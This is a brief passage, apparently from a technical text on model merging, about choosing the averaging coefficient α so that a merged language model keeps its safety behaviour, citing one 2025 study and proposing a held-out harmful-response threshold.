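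One remedy is to consider safety when choosing α. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) averages a model given extra safety training with the original, using the largest α up to 0.5 that keeps accuracy on a common-sense test within 0.05 of the original's. A similar rule for adding a new skill could use the largest α that keeps harmful responses below a set limit in every category, measured on prompts not used in the final test.
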